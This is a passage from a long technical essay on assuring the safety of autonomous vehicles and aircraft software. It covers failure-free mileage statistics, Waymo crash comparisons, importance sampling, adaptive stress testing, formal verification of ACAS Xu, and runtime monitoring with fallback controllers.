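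The rate has changed little since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, gives projected rates of 1.10 for 2025 and 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, though the first-quarter rate is usually the lowest of the year or close to it.

| Death rate to rule out, per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
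| 1.09 (RAND's figure) | 275 million |
| 1.10 (US, 2025) | 272 million |
| 0.99 (US, first quarter of 2026) | 303 million |
| 0.11 (ten times better than 2025) | 2.7 billion |
| 0.011 (100 times better than 2025) | 27 billion |

A safe car can easily fail this test. The method is designed to give a car exactly as dangerous as the average driver a 5 per cent chance of covering the distance without a death. A car twice as safe has only a 22 per cent chance, and a car ten times as safe still fails about one time in four. If one death occurs, the fleet needs a total of 431 million miles to support the same claim against the 2025 rate, and if two occur, it needs 572 million.

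### Why testing can't reach one failure in a billion hours

Two 1993 papers, one by Ricky Butler and George Finelli at NASA and the other by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in London, explained why testing alone cannot show that a system meets the aviation target. Both papers were about ordinary software rather than the trained networks that now drive some cars.

Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the central result as a rule of thumb. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has about a 50–50 chance of running for another n hours without failing. The rule follows from treating every failure rate as equally likely at the outset. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving a further s hours is then t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t and 9 per cent when s is ten times t.

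Even this modest confidence about a billion hours of operation would therefore require a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take more than a century.

Butler and Finelli also argued that engineers can't reduce the testing needed by having several teams write the same program separately and running the versions side by side. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two would rarely fail together. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and proving that the failures are independent to the required degree takes as much testing as the original problem.

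### What prior evidence adds

Airliners get certified because their makers analyse the design and check the software against its requirements, in addition to running tests. This work gives the makers reason to believe that no dangerous fault remains. Bayesian methods let an assessor combine that belief with test results.

In a simple version, the assessor first states a probability θ that the system contains no dangerous fault. If there is a fault, the system fails at some unknown rate λ. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is

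[θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λ(t + s))] / [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λt)].

The assessor then uses the value of λ that makes this chance smallest, which is why the method is called conservative Bayesian inference. With θ at 95 per cent and 10,000 hours of failure-free testing, the chance of running another 100,000 hours without failure is at least 96 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for an assessor who has only the test result. Bloomfield and Rushby express the benefit as a tenfold multiplier, so n hours of failure-free testing support a forecast of 10n more hours without failure.

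Most of that confidence came from the assessor's prior belief that the system had a 95 per cent chance of never failing dangerously. The 10,000 hours of testing raised the forecast by about one percentage point. If θ starts at 50 per cent, the same test gives a forecast of about 60 per cent. The calculation is only as good as the reasons for the prior belief, and a manufacturer has an obvious interest in stating a high θ.

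Bloomfield and Rushby add a second step, which they call bootstrapping. A new system starts with few copies, so its makers might need confidence in only 100,000 hours of operation for the first year, and 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. A first year without failures then supports a forecast for a larger fleet in the second, and so on, though early users face more uncertainty than later ones.

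Both steps depend on a prior belief that engineers can justify. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that they can do so for trained networks, because the designers can't explain in detail why the networks behave as they do. Porter and colleagues suggest a gradual approach modelled on the training of hospital doctors. The armed forces would field a system's least risky capability under supervision and meanwhile record what the system would have done with the riskier ones. Simulation can further reduce the number of live trials if it is realistic enough.

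### New software and new streets

Failure-free miles are evidence about the software that drove them and the streets it drove on. Suppose a fleet covers 270 million miles without a death, then receives a new software release and covers 10 million more, also without a death. Counting all 280 million miles gives an upper limit of 1.07 deaths per 100 million miles, just below the US average, but counting only the new release's miles gives an upper limit of 30, which is 27 times the average.

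The sensible answer usually lies between these, because most of the software is unchanged. Engineers could give each old mile a tenth of its original weight, for example, which brings the limit to about eight. They can't determine from the crash data whether a tenth is right, so they have to examine what changed and repeat their earlier tests. Even a small change can matter a great deal, as Uber's code for discarding an object's history did. The same applies to corrections, including the software that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has installed in its recalls.

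A safety record from one city may not carry over to another. Waymo publishes its mileage and crash rates alongside estimates of human crash rates on the same kinds of streets. The human estimate for crashes with any injury is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so miles in the two cities are not equivalent. In the Atlanta area, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026 with no crash that killed or seriously injured anyone, which Waymo presents as a 100 per cent reduction. Human drivers would be expected to have about two such crashes over that distance, but there is about a 15 per cent chance that they would have none by luck alone. None of the cities in Waymo's data has much snow, so the record is no guide to driving in it.

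### Waymo's record against human drivers

The newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Kusano and colleagues took Waymo's crashes from companies' mandatory reports to NHTSA, and built the human benchmarks from police crash records and official traffic estimates for the same areas. They left out freeways, where the driverless service did not then run, and sorted the crashes into 11 types. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, they found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections and 92 per cent fewer with pedestrians.

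The first of those figures is based on a small number of serious crashes. At Waymo's present benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 12 over that distance, so an 85 per cent reduction leaves about two. This gives a rough 95 per cent interval for the reduction of 40 to 98 per cent.

Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million driverless miles, driven up to June 2026 in five metropolitan areas. These newer results have not been peer reviewed. Waymo publishes the reductions in the table below, and the crash counts are calculated from its figures. The intervals use the standard method for counts of rare events, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates, and treat the human benchmark as exact.

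| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. In front-to-rear collisions, they had 88 where human drivers would have had 169. Front-to-rear collisions now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

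IIHS offers a more independent check. Teoh and colleagues started with 977 separate incidents from all driverless operators' reports between July 2021 and December 2024, and excluded about a quarter, such as those on private property. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on the final coding. Only Waymo had published enough mileage data to calculate crash rates. Collision Repair Mag gives the totals as 64 Waymo crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, against 900,509 human crashes in about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40 per cent less often. The study is a preprint awaiting journal review.

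The two sets of results differ widely in San Francisco, where IIHS found a reduction of 35 per cent and Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. They cover different outcomes and years. IIHS also used drivers across the whole urban area as its benchmark, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable, but a result that depends on it this much needs outside scrutiny.

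The gap is wider still in Austin, where IIHS found a crash rate 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, but based on only about 555,000 miles. About two crashes would be normal over that distance, so one more or one fewer would have changed the result by roughly half. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo supplies the mileage in all these studies, including the one by IIHS, and US companies have no general duty to publish their mileage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoids this problem by studying what kinds of crashes driverless cars have, which requires no mileage and covers every operator. The share of driverless crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share for human drivers, depending on the definitions. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless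 cars were struck from behind about eight times as often as they struck the vehicle ahead. These results are consistent with Waymo's, but they can't show that driverless cars crash less often overall. Jang also used a language model to classify the crash descriptions, and its classifications tended to follow the operators' account of who hit whom.

Human drivers often fail to report minor crashes, but Waymo must report them. Waymo therefore raises the human benchmark for injury crashes, using an estimate that 32 per cent of them are never reported to the police. The correction is uncertain, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent, instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injury or deploy an airbag, which if anything understates its advantage there.

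In *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Jacobs questions using the average driver as a benchmark, since the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A related objection is that Waymo's cars are simply newer, which insurance data partly answer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study compared Waymo with human drivers, both good and bad, in the latest generation of cars, and found that Waymo had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injury.

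Jacobs also notes that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes. Crashes are milder on slower streets. Waymo's benchmark partly corrects for this difference by leaving out freeways and accounting for where in each city its cars drive. It does not account for the time of day, because the official traffic figures are yearly averages.

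Empty cars are a harder problem, because a driverless taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes Jang compared and 66 per cent of the crashes with human drivers. For driverless cars with passengers the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. They must also account for some of Waymo's reduction in injuries. However, they can't explain why Waymo's cars had 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and they are unlikely to explain the fall in airbag deployments.

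Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police records leave out such vehicles too. It also leaves a crash out of the serious-injury count if it can't obtain the police report in time. That count is only three, so a few missing crashes would matter more than in other categories, although two more would still leave a reduction of 91 per cent.

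### Whether the mileage supports a claim about deaths

Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. IIHS found no fatal crash in the reports for 2021 to 2024, but zero in almost 50 million miles rules out only rates above about six per 100 million miles, more than five times the US average. The longer record, of 271.3 million miles, includes three crashes in a category that combines deaths and serious injuries. Even if nobody died in them, the upper limit is 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is no better than the US death rate for 2025. The limit rises to 1.75 if one of the crashes was fatal and to 2.86 if all three were.

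The US average is also a poor benchmark here. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts deaths, while Waymo counts each of its vehicles involved in a crash. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national figures count one death, but a count by vehicle would be two. The right benchmark for Waymo's streets, counted by vehicle, could be well above 1.10 per 100 million miles. If it were two, Waymo's record would support the claim if it included one fatal crash, but not if it included two.

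The evidence on serious injury and death combined is much stronger, and it indicates that deaths are probably fewer. Estimating the number of deaths from it requires assuming that a serious Waymo crash is no more likely to be fatal than a serious crash by a human driver. That may well be true, but three crashes are too few to test it, and they provide no evidence about a rare fault that would affect the whole fleet at once.

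More driving would help. Waymo covered about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the fleet would reach 572 million miles around the end of 2027, which is the distance needed to match the 2025 average if two of the three crashes were fatal and no others followed. That calculation treats every software release since the service began as the same system.

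## Searching for rare failures by simulation and proof

Engineers can test a simulated car against the same cyclist 1,000 times without hurting anybody. But most simulated driving is as uneventful as real driving, so simulation alone doesn't make rare failures easy to find. Engineers therefore make dangerous events more frequent in the simulation, or search for them deliberately. For small components, they can sometimes replace trials with a mathematical proof.

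### The cost of plain random simulation

In the simplest method, called Monte Carlo simulation, engineers draw traffic, weather and sensor errors at random, at their natural frequencies, and count the failures. If each run fails with a small probability p, then n runs should produce about np failures. The relative standard error of the estimate, which is its typical error as a share of the true value, is about

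1/√(np).

Estimating a failure probability with an error of 10 per cent therefore requires observing about 100 failures. If the probability is one in a million, engineers need about 100 million runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that each tenfold drop in the failure probability requires ten times as many runs.

In a study described below, Warner, Eddy and colleagues tested a commercial driverless truck's software in a detailed simulator, and each run took about 47 seconds. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one machine about 150 years. Ten thousand machines would finish in under six days, but they would have to repeat the runs after every software change, and estimating a failure probability of one in a billion would take them 15 years. Faster computers may not help much. The Department of Defense warns that some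 autonomy software is designed to run only at normal speed, so speeding up the clock makes the simulation less realistic.

### Importance sampling

Engineers can reduce the number of runs by making dangerous events more common and then correcting for the change. They first write down how likely each event is in natural traffic. They then choose altered probabilities that favour dangerous events, and run the simulation with those. Each run that ends in a crash gets a weight, which is the probability of that run's events in natural traffic divided by their probability in the altered traffic. Finally, engineers add up the weights and divide by the total number of runs, including those without a crash:

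estimated crash probability = (1/n) × sum over crashes of p(x)/q(x),

where x is the sequence of events in a run, p(x) is its natural probability and q(x) its altered one.

Suppose a driverless car crashes only if another car cuts in front of it and then brakes hard. Each event happens in one run in 1,000, independently of the other, so the crash probability is one in a million. Engineers alter the simulation so that each event happens in half the runs. About a quarter of runs now end in a crash, and to correct for this, the engineers give each crash a weight of (0.001/0.5) × (0.001/0.5), or four in a million. In 300 runs they should see about 75 crashes. The estimate is 75 × 0.000004/300, or one in a million, with a relative standard error of 10 per cent. Plain simulation would need 100 million runs for the same precision.

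The method works badly when engineers make the wrong events common. Suppose the car also hits any child who runs out from behind a parked van, which happens in two runs in a million, and the engineers did not think to make that more frequent. The true crash probability is then three in a million, but there is a 99.9 per cent chance that no child appears in 300 runs, in which case the estimate will stay near one in a million. If a child does appear, in a run with no cut-in and no hard braking, that one crash has a weight of about four and raises the estimate to more than one in 75. Almost every estimate would be wrong, even though their average over a huge number of repetitions would be right.

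*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies the method to language models, calls this problem under-coverage. It gets worse in long simulations, because the ratios for successive events multiply and a single weight can become enormous. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) limits the weights by mixing natural runs in with the altered ones. If a tenth of the runs are natural, no weight can exceed ten. This limits the effect of any one strange run, but it doesn't help engineers find the child.

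### Training other traffic to be dangerous

The engineers in the example knew which two events to make more common. In real traffic, many drivers make decisions several times a second, and nobody can list by hand the combinations that matter. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose these combinations. They took the natural probability of each manoeuvre from records of human driving. The network learned when to make a nearby simulated vehicle do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and with what probability, while the rest of the traffic drove naturally. The researchers rewarded it for making the crash estimate more precise rather than for causing as many crashes as possible, which could miss important kinds of failure.

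Such training normally fails because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and teaches the network nothing. Feng and colleagues cut those moments out of the training data and joined up the rest, hence "dense" in the title. In one comparison, a network trained with 99.3 per cent of the time steps removed learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

The table shows how many tests each method needed for a 90 per cent confidence interval extending 30 per cent either side of the estimate. The last two rows come from tests of a real car on a test track, where the car's software reacted to virtual vehicles.

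| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

The evidence is strongest for the first row, because the researchers also simulated 234 million tests in natural traffic. Cars crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic, but after weighting, the two crash rates agreed to within the precision of the experiment. The claimed maximum speed-up of 100,000 times depends on the track tests, and driving 25 million of those as a check is infeasible. An estimate from 117 runs can also appear stable because a rare crash with a large weight hasn't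 happened yet. The study varied only the moving vehicles and the shape of the road, not conditions such as weather.

### Autoware's results in 2026

Several of the same researchers have since built a full assessment around this method, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They propose that an independent tester first examine a car's basic skills, as in a human driving test, and then measure its crash rate in simulated traffic. They include the basic skills because, according to a study they cite, over 90 per cent of autonomous vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

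*Part II* (2026) applied both tests to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test town. The cut-in test used 11,701 recorded cut-ins and graded each case by how hard the car had to brake compared with human drivers. It ran every case three times, and one collision was enough to fail the skill.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. It hit nobody at crosswalks, but it hit people crossing elsewhere in 79 per cent of the tests. That figure isn't a rate for ordinary streets, because the tests deliberately included many dangerous cases, but Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe. In the simulated traffic, Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, compared with once every 330,000 miles for human drivers in Michigan. The researchers also found that it stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault they hadn't known about, and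 its developers fixed it.

Autoware is widely used in research, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not match commercial systems. It also drives poorly, crashing once every 330 miles, which makes this an easy test of the method. Plain simulation would measure that crash rate to within 10 per cent in about 33,000 miles, so engineers hardly need importance sampling here, though they would for a car that crashes 1,000 times less often.

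### Adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling estimates how often a system fails. Engineers use adaptive stress testing to find the most likely way for it to fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, demonstrated it by looking for near-collisions between aircraft that used a prototype collision-avoidance system. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the task as choosing a sequence of disturbances to

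maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ being a failure,

where each s is a state of the simulated world and each a is a disturbance, such as an error in a sensor reading.

A search program picks a disturbance. The simulator then advances one step and returns the probability of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. The program scores more points for likely disturbances and loses points if the run ends without a failure. Over many runs, it learns which sequences of disturbances score well. It doesn't need access to the internals of the system under test.

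The scoring favours several small errors over one large error. Suppose a truck will hit a car if it misjudges the car's position by four standard deviations once, or by one standard deviation ten times in a row. With normally distributed noise, the ten small errors are about 20 times as likely as the large one, so the program should select them. Engineers who looked only for large sensor faults could easily miss that sequence.

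Lee also describes a version of the method that searches for situations in which one system fails and another doesn't. An assurer could use it to find what has got worse in a new software release since the last one, which would be quicker than collecting failure-free miles again.

Most early demonstrations used simple driving programs that crash easily. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on the commercial truck software by simulating a car cutting in and adding noise to the truck's estimate of the car's position. In plain random runs, a standard academic driving program crashed 40 per cent of the time. The commercial software didn't crash in any of 2,000 such runs, which rules out only failure rates above about 0.15 per cent. With adaptive stress testing, 94.6 per cent of 300 runs ended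 in a collision. That percentage measures how well the search worked and doesn't indicate how often the truck would crash on a road.

Warner and colleagues also tried a second method, in which a generative model repeatedly learns from the noise sequences that brought the vehicles closest together. It produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied than the stress test's and came from much likelier noise. The stress test is meant to find the likeliest failure, but it kept repeating one pattern of less likely noise. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) had already reported this repetition in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, along with a tendency to find crashes that no driver could avoid. They reduced both problems by building knowledge of driving into the score. The generative method also found unavoidable crashes. In four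 of its nine collisions, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could, leaving five that engineers could blame on the software.

Warner and colleagues assumed the noise in these tests. They set its size as an upper limit on sensor error, so they argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe. But a sensor could stay within that limit and still make the same error many times in a row, which is extremely improbable if each error is independent of the last. Noise in an object's position also can't represent changes in how the software labels the object, like those that misled Uber's software in Tempe.

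### Counting combinations of conditions

Testers of life-critical aviation software measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the decisions in the code. A trained network has no such decisions to count. In *Assured Autonomy: problems and possible solutions*, Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology propose measuring which conditions the tests include instead. They point out that accidents often happen only when several conditions occur together.

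Their worked example has four conditions, each present or absent, and four tests. The names of the conditions here are invented.

| Test | Rain | Night | Person outside a crossing | Parked van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each of the six pairs of conditions can occur in four ways, which makes 24 combinations. These tests cover 19 of them, or 79 per cent. The missing five include rain at night and a person outside a crossing by day. The tests include such a person only at night, so if the car hit one, the testers couldn't tell whether darkness was the cause.

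Twenty yes-or-no conditions have over a million full combinations, but eight well-chosen tests can cover every pair. Kuhn and colleagues also use pair coverage to compare sets of training data, such as those for networks that detect aeroplanes in satellite images of California. A network trained on 21,151 images of the south got worse when applied to the north, while one trained on only 10,849 images of the north worked equally well in the south. Of the pairs of image features found in the north, 12 per cent never occurred in the southern images, while only 2 per cent of the southern pairs were missing from the northern images. This is a single example, but it shows why a larger data set can prepare a network less well for new conditions.

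Testing every pair of conditions can still miss failures that need three, such as one that Kuhn and colleagues mention involving rain, the direction of the sun and the angle of the car. It also ignores the order of events, unless testers count sequences as well, and gives a common harmless pair the same weight as a rare deadly one. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) addresses the last problem by ranking conditions by risk and stating where there is too little evidence. In a trial on pedestrian-detection software, selecting the riskiest cases uncovered 98.5 per cent of the critical failures, compared with 34.0 per cent for random selection. But both methods used existing test data, so neither could reveal a failure absent from those data. A coverage score has the same weakness because it measures only the share of listed conditions that were tested.

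### Proving a collision-avoidance network safe

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a model of the system can never fail in a specified way. The proof covers every case within the model, however rare.

Researchers have tried this many times on ACAS Xu, a system that tells a crewless aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. The original design looked up its advice in tables of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for older aircraft computers. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), an alternative design replaced the tables with 45 small neural networks that take up about 3 megabytes. The networks only approximate the tables, so researchers had to check whether the system was still safe.

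Most of the early proofs concerned a single piece of advice, for example that the network will command a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that this doesn't prove the aircraft will miss each other. The turn may be too slow, or the network may change its advice a second later. A proof of safety has to include how the aircraft move and what the network advises next.

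Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions, which they defined as any approach within 500 feet at the same altitude. They divided all such situations into small cells and calculated where the aircraft could have been one second before reaching each cell. They ran the network on those earlier positions and kept the ones where it would have given the advice that led to the collision. They repeated this second by second. If they eventually found no earlier positions to keep, the system was safe. If they got back to positions where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where every encounter begins, the system could steer an aircraft from a safe distance into a collision.

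To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network, so a proof would apply to the rounded system. When the proof failed, they made the grid finer until they also found collisions with the original networks, which showed that the early prototype was unsafe. They could prove the rounded system safe only under tighter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed.

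Bak and Tran assumed that the sensors made no errors, the aircraft responded at once, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. These generous assumptions make the negative result strong, because a system that causes collisions under ideal conditions can't be presumed safe in worse ones. A positive result under the same assumptions would be much weaker, because it would not cover a faulty radar, a delayed response or another aircraft that turned. It would also leave parts of the flight unchecked, because Bak and Tran tested for collisions only once a second. In that time, two aircraft approaching head-on at the highest speeds allowed get 2,400 feet closer, enough to cross the whole collision zone undetected. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could cover the time between checks.

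Other proofs have succeeded for controllers that receive a handful of numbers, such as distance and heading. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified two simplified systems inspired by early ACAS designs, and *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) develops proofs that hold for unlimited time. A neural network that processes a car's camera images receives millions of pixels, and nobody can state mathematically which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian, so there is no complete specification to verify the network against. Proof is more promising for small, simple parts, such as a fallback controller.

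### What the simulator's makers didn't imagine

All these methods depend on a model of the world, and the main objection to them is that the model omits whatever its makers didn't think of. If a simulator contains no children, the probability of a child running into the road is zero, and reweighting can't change that. The model can also get probabilities wrong. The worked example assumed that cut-ins and hard braking were independent. If drivers who have just cut in are really ten times as likely to brake hard, the true crash probability is ten in a million, but the simulation will still give one in a million however many times engineers run it.

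Some omissions are deliberate, as when *TeraSim* (2025), in an earlier test of Autoware, gave the planning software the true position of every surrounding object. This is a reasonable way to test planning, but it cannot reveal a labelling failure like Uber's. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) adds that rare-event simulations commonly use simplified traffic models, which can make the interactions less realistic. A survey, *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), warns that software designed to produce dangerous scenes can produce impossible ones, so a car that improves at handling them may be no safer on the road.

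One reply is to check the simulator against field data. Liu and colleagues did this, and their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The mix of crash types was also close to the real mix in Ann Arbor. This is good evidence about how human drivers crash into each other, but weaker evidence about how they behave around a driverless car, which may brake when they don't expect it. The researchers also had no real data to compare with their simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times. The Department of Defense advises testers to compare the spread of results as well as the average, and to use government-owned simulators, which keeps the developer's goals out of the evaluation. An assurer could go further by withholding a year of incident reports from the simulator's makers and counting how many of those incidents the simulator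 could have produced.

Another reply is to include real equipment in the test. The US military does this in what it calls live, virtual and constructive testing, where real machines operate alongside simulated ones, some controlled by people and some by software. Feng and colleagues' car on the test track is a civilian example, with real brakes, tyres and computer delays but no risk of a real collision. Virtual cars don't reflect radar, though, so such a test reveals less about the sensors. For aircraft, the Department of Defense suggests moving autonomy software in stages from a simulation to cheap drones, then to a modified fighter such as the X-62A, and finally to the aircraft it is meant for.

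These steps do catch errors. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for grabbing space debris, which engineers checked against 20 requirements using proof, simulation and a physical test rig. Some requirements that the arm appeared to meet in simulation were a problem on the real hardware. The Department of Defense treats simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against using it as a replacement.

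In adversarial testing, people or software try to make the system fail. A team of testers may try things the designers never considered, such as a false satellite signal or a mirror held up to a camera, and engineers can then add the successful attacks to the simulator. The Department of Defense cautions that the team's assumptions about an enemy may also be wrong. The team's successes are still easier to trust than its failures, because engineers can repeat a successful attack on a test track to confirm that it is real, while a team that finds nothing may have failed only because it ran out of ideas.

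## Monitoring the system as it runs and falling back safely

However well engineers test a system, it will probably meet dangerous situations that they never found. They can prepare for this by adding a runtime monitor and a fallback, a combination called runtime assurance. Its advantage over testing is that the monitor only has to assess the system's current situation, while testers have to anticipate every situation it might meet. But the monitor can be wrong, and the fallback can itself cause harm.

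### The Simplex design

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) traces it to a 1998 paper on upgrading control systems safely while they run. Simplex pairs a capable but unproven controller, such as a trained network that can drive across a city, with one simple enough for engineers to analyse completely, which may do no more than brake and stay in its lane. A monitor tracks the machine's state, and a switching rule determines when the simple controller takes over.

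The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still bring the machine to safety. If engineers can prove that the simple controller, the monitor and the switching rule all work, they don't need to prove anything about the capable controller. A company that retrains its driving network every month loses much of the evidence from earlier failure-free miles, but this safety argument still holds as long as the vehicle, the monitor and the simple controller stay the same.

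Bloomfield and Rushby note that the 2017 edition of ASTM F3269, an industry standard for uncrewed aircraft, endorsed this approach. The standard covers ways to keep an aircraft's behaviour within safe bounds when some of its functions are too complex to certify in the usual way. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that a monitor and a fallback make the whole system more complex and can introduce new hazards.

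### When the switch has to happen

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and half a second passes between the decision to switch and the moment the brakes take effect. The distance the car needs is

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres,

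where v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking. The monitor must therefore switch while at least 26.25 metres of clear road remain. If it checks only ten times a second, the car covers 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch whenever it finds less than 27.75 metres.

This guarantee depends on good grip and prompt detection. The table shows what happens if one or both fail while the monitor still uses the original limit of 26.25 metres.

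| Conditions | Distance needed | Result of switching at 26.25 metres |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 26.25 m | The car stops just in time |
| A wet road halves the braking | 45 m | Impact at 10.6 m/s |
| The sensors register the obstacle half a second late | 33.75 m | Impact at 9.5 m/s |
| Both | 52.5 m | Impact at 12.5 m/s |

Engineers could protect against wet roads by always switching at 45 metres, but on dry roads the car would then brake for many things it could have handled normally. They could instead have the car estimate the grip as it drives, but that estimate can also be wrong. Neither change helps when a person steps out ten metres ahead, because the car is already too close to stop. To allow for that, the monitor would have to slow the car wherever somebody might step out, which requires predicting what people will do, something Uber's software failed to do in Tempe.

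### Monitors that share the system's blind spots

A monitor can only react to what its sensors and software detect. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore separate monitors that engineers can assure by conventional means from monitors that themselves depend on AI. For example, if a drone is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can check its position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. A monitor that checks a driverless car's planned movements usually depends on AI, because it relies on trained networks to locate other road users. If those networks fail to detect a pedestrian, the monitor will approve a path that hits the pedestrian.

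One way round this is a simple emergency braking system with its own conventional software, like the one Uber switched off in the Volvo. Bloomfield and Rushby object that it covers too few hazards. A US study sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are collisions with something straight ahead. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that existing emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. The cause of an emergency may matter little in the last second, when a car can only brake or swerve, but the system still has to detect the emergency and choose correctly between the two.

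Sometimes engineers can change the task so that a simple monitor is enough. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus on its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians and cyclists in traffic. When the task can't be changed this way, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layers of protection like those at nuclear power stations, where a control system runs the plant, a second system intervenes if the plant approaches its limits, and a highly assured third system can shut it down. A car could similarly have a main driving system, a separately trained safety system, and a simple emergency brake that rarely has to act.

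Multiplying the layers' failure rates would overstate the protection, because a scene that confuses one trained network may well confuse another.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor compares each new input with the main system's training data and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. For a camera image, engineers can measure how far the network's internal representation lies from its representations of the training images. They can also run several separately trained networks and check whether their outputs differ. Using the network's own confidence score takes less computation, but the score is a poor signal because it can be very high for objects unlike anything in the training data.

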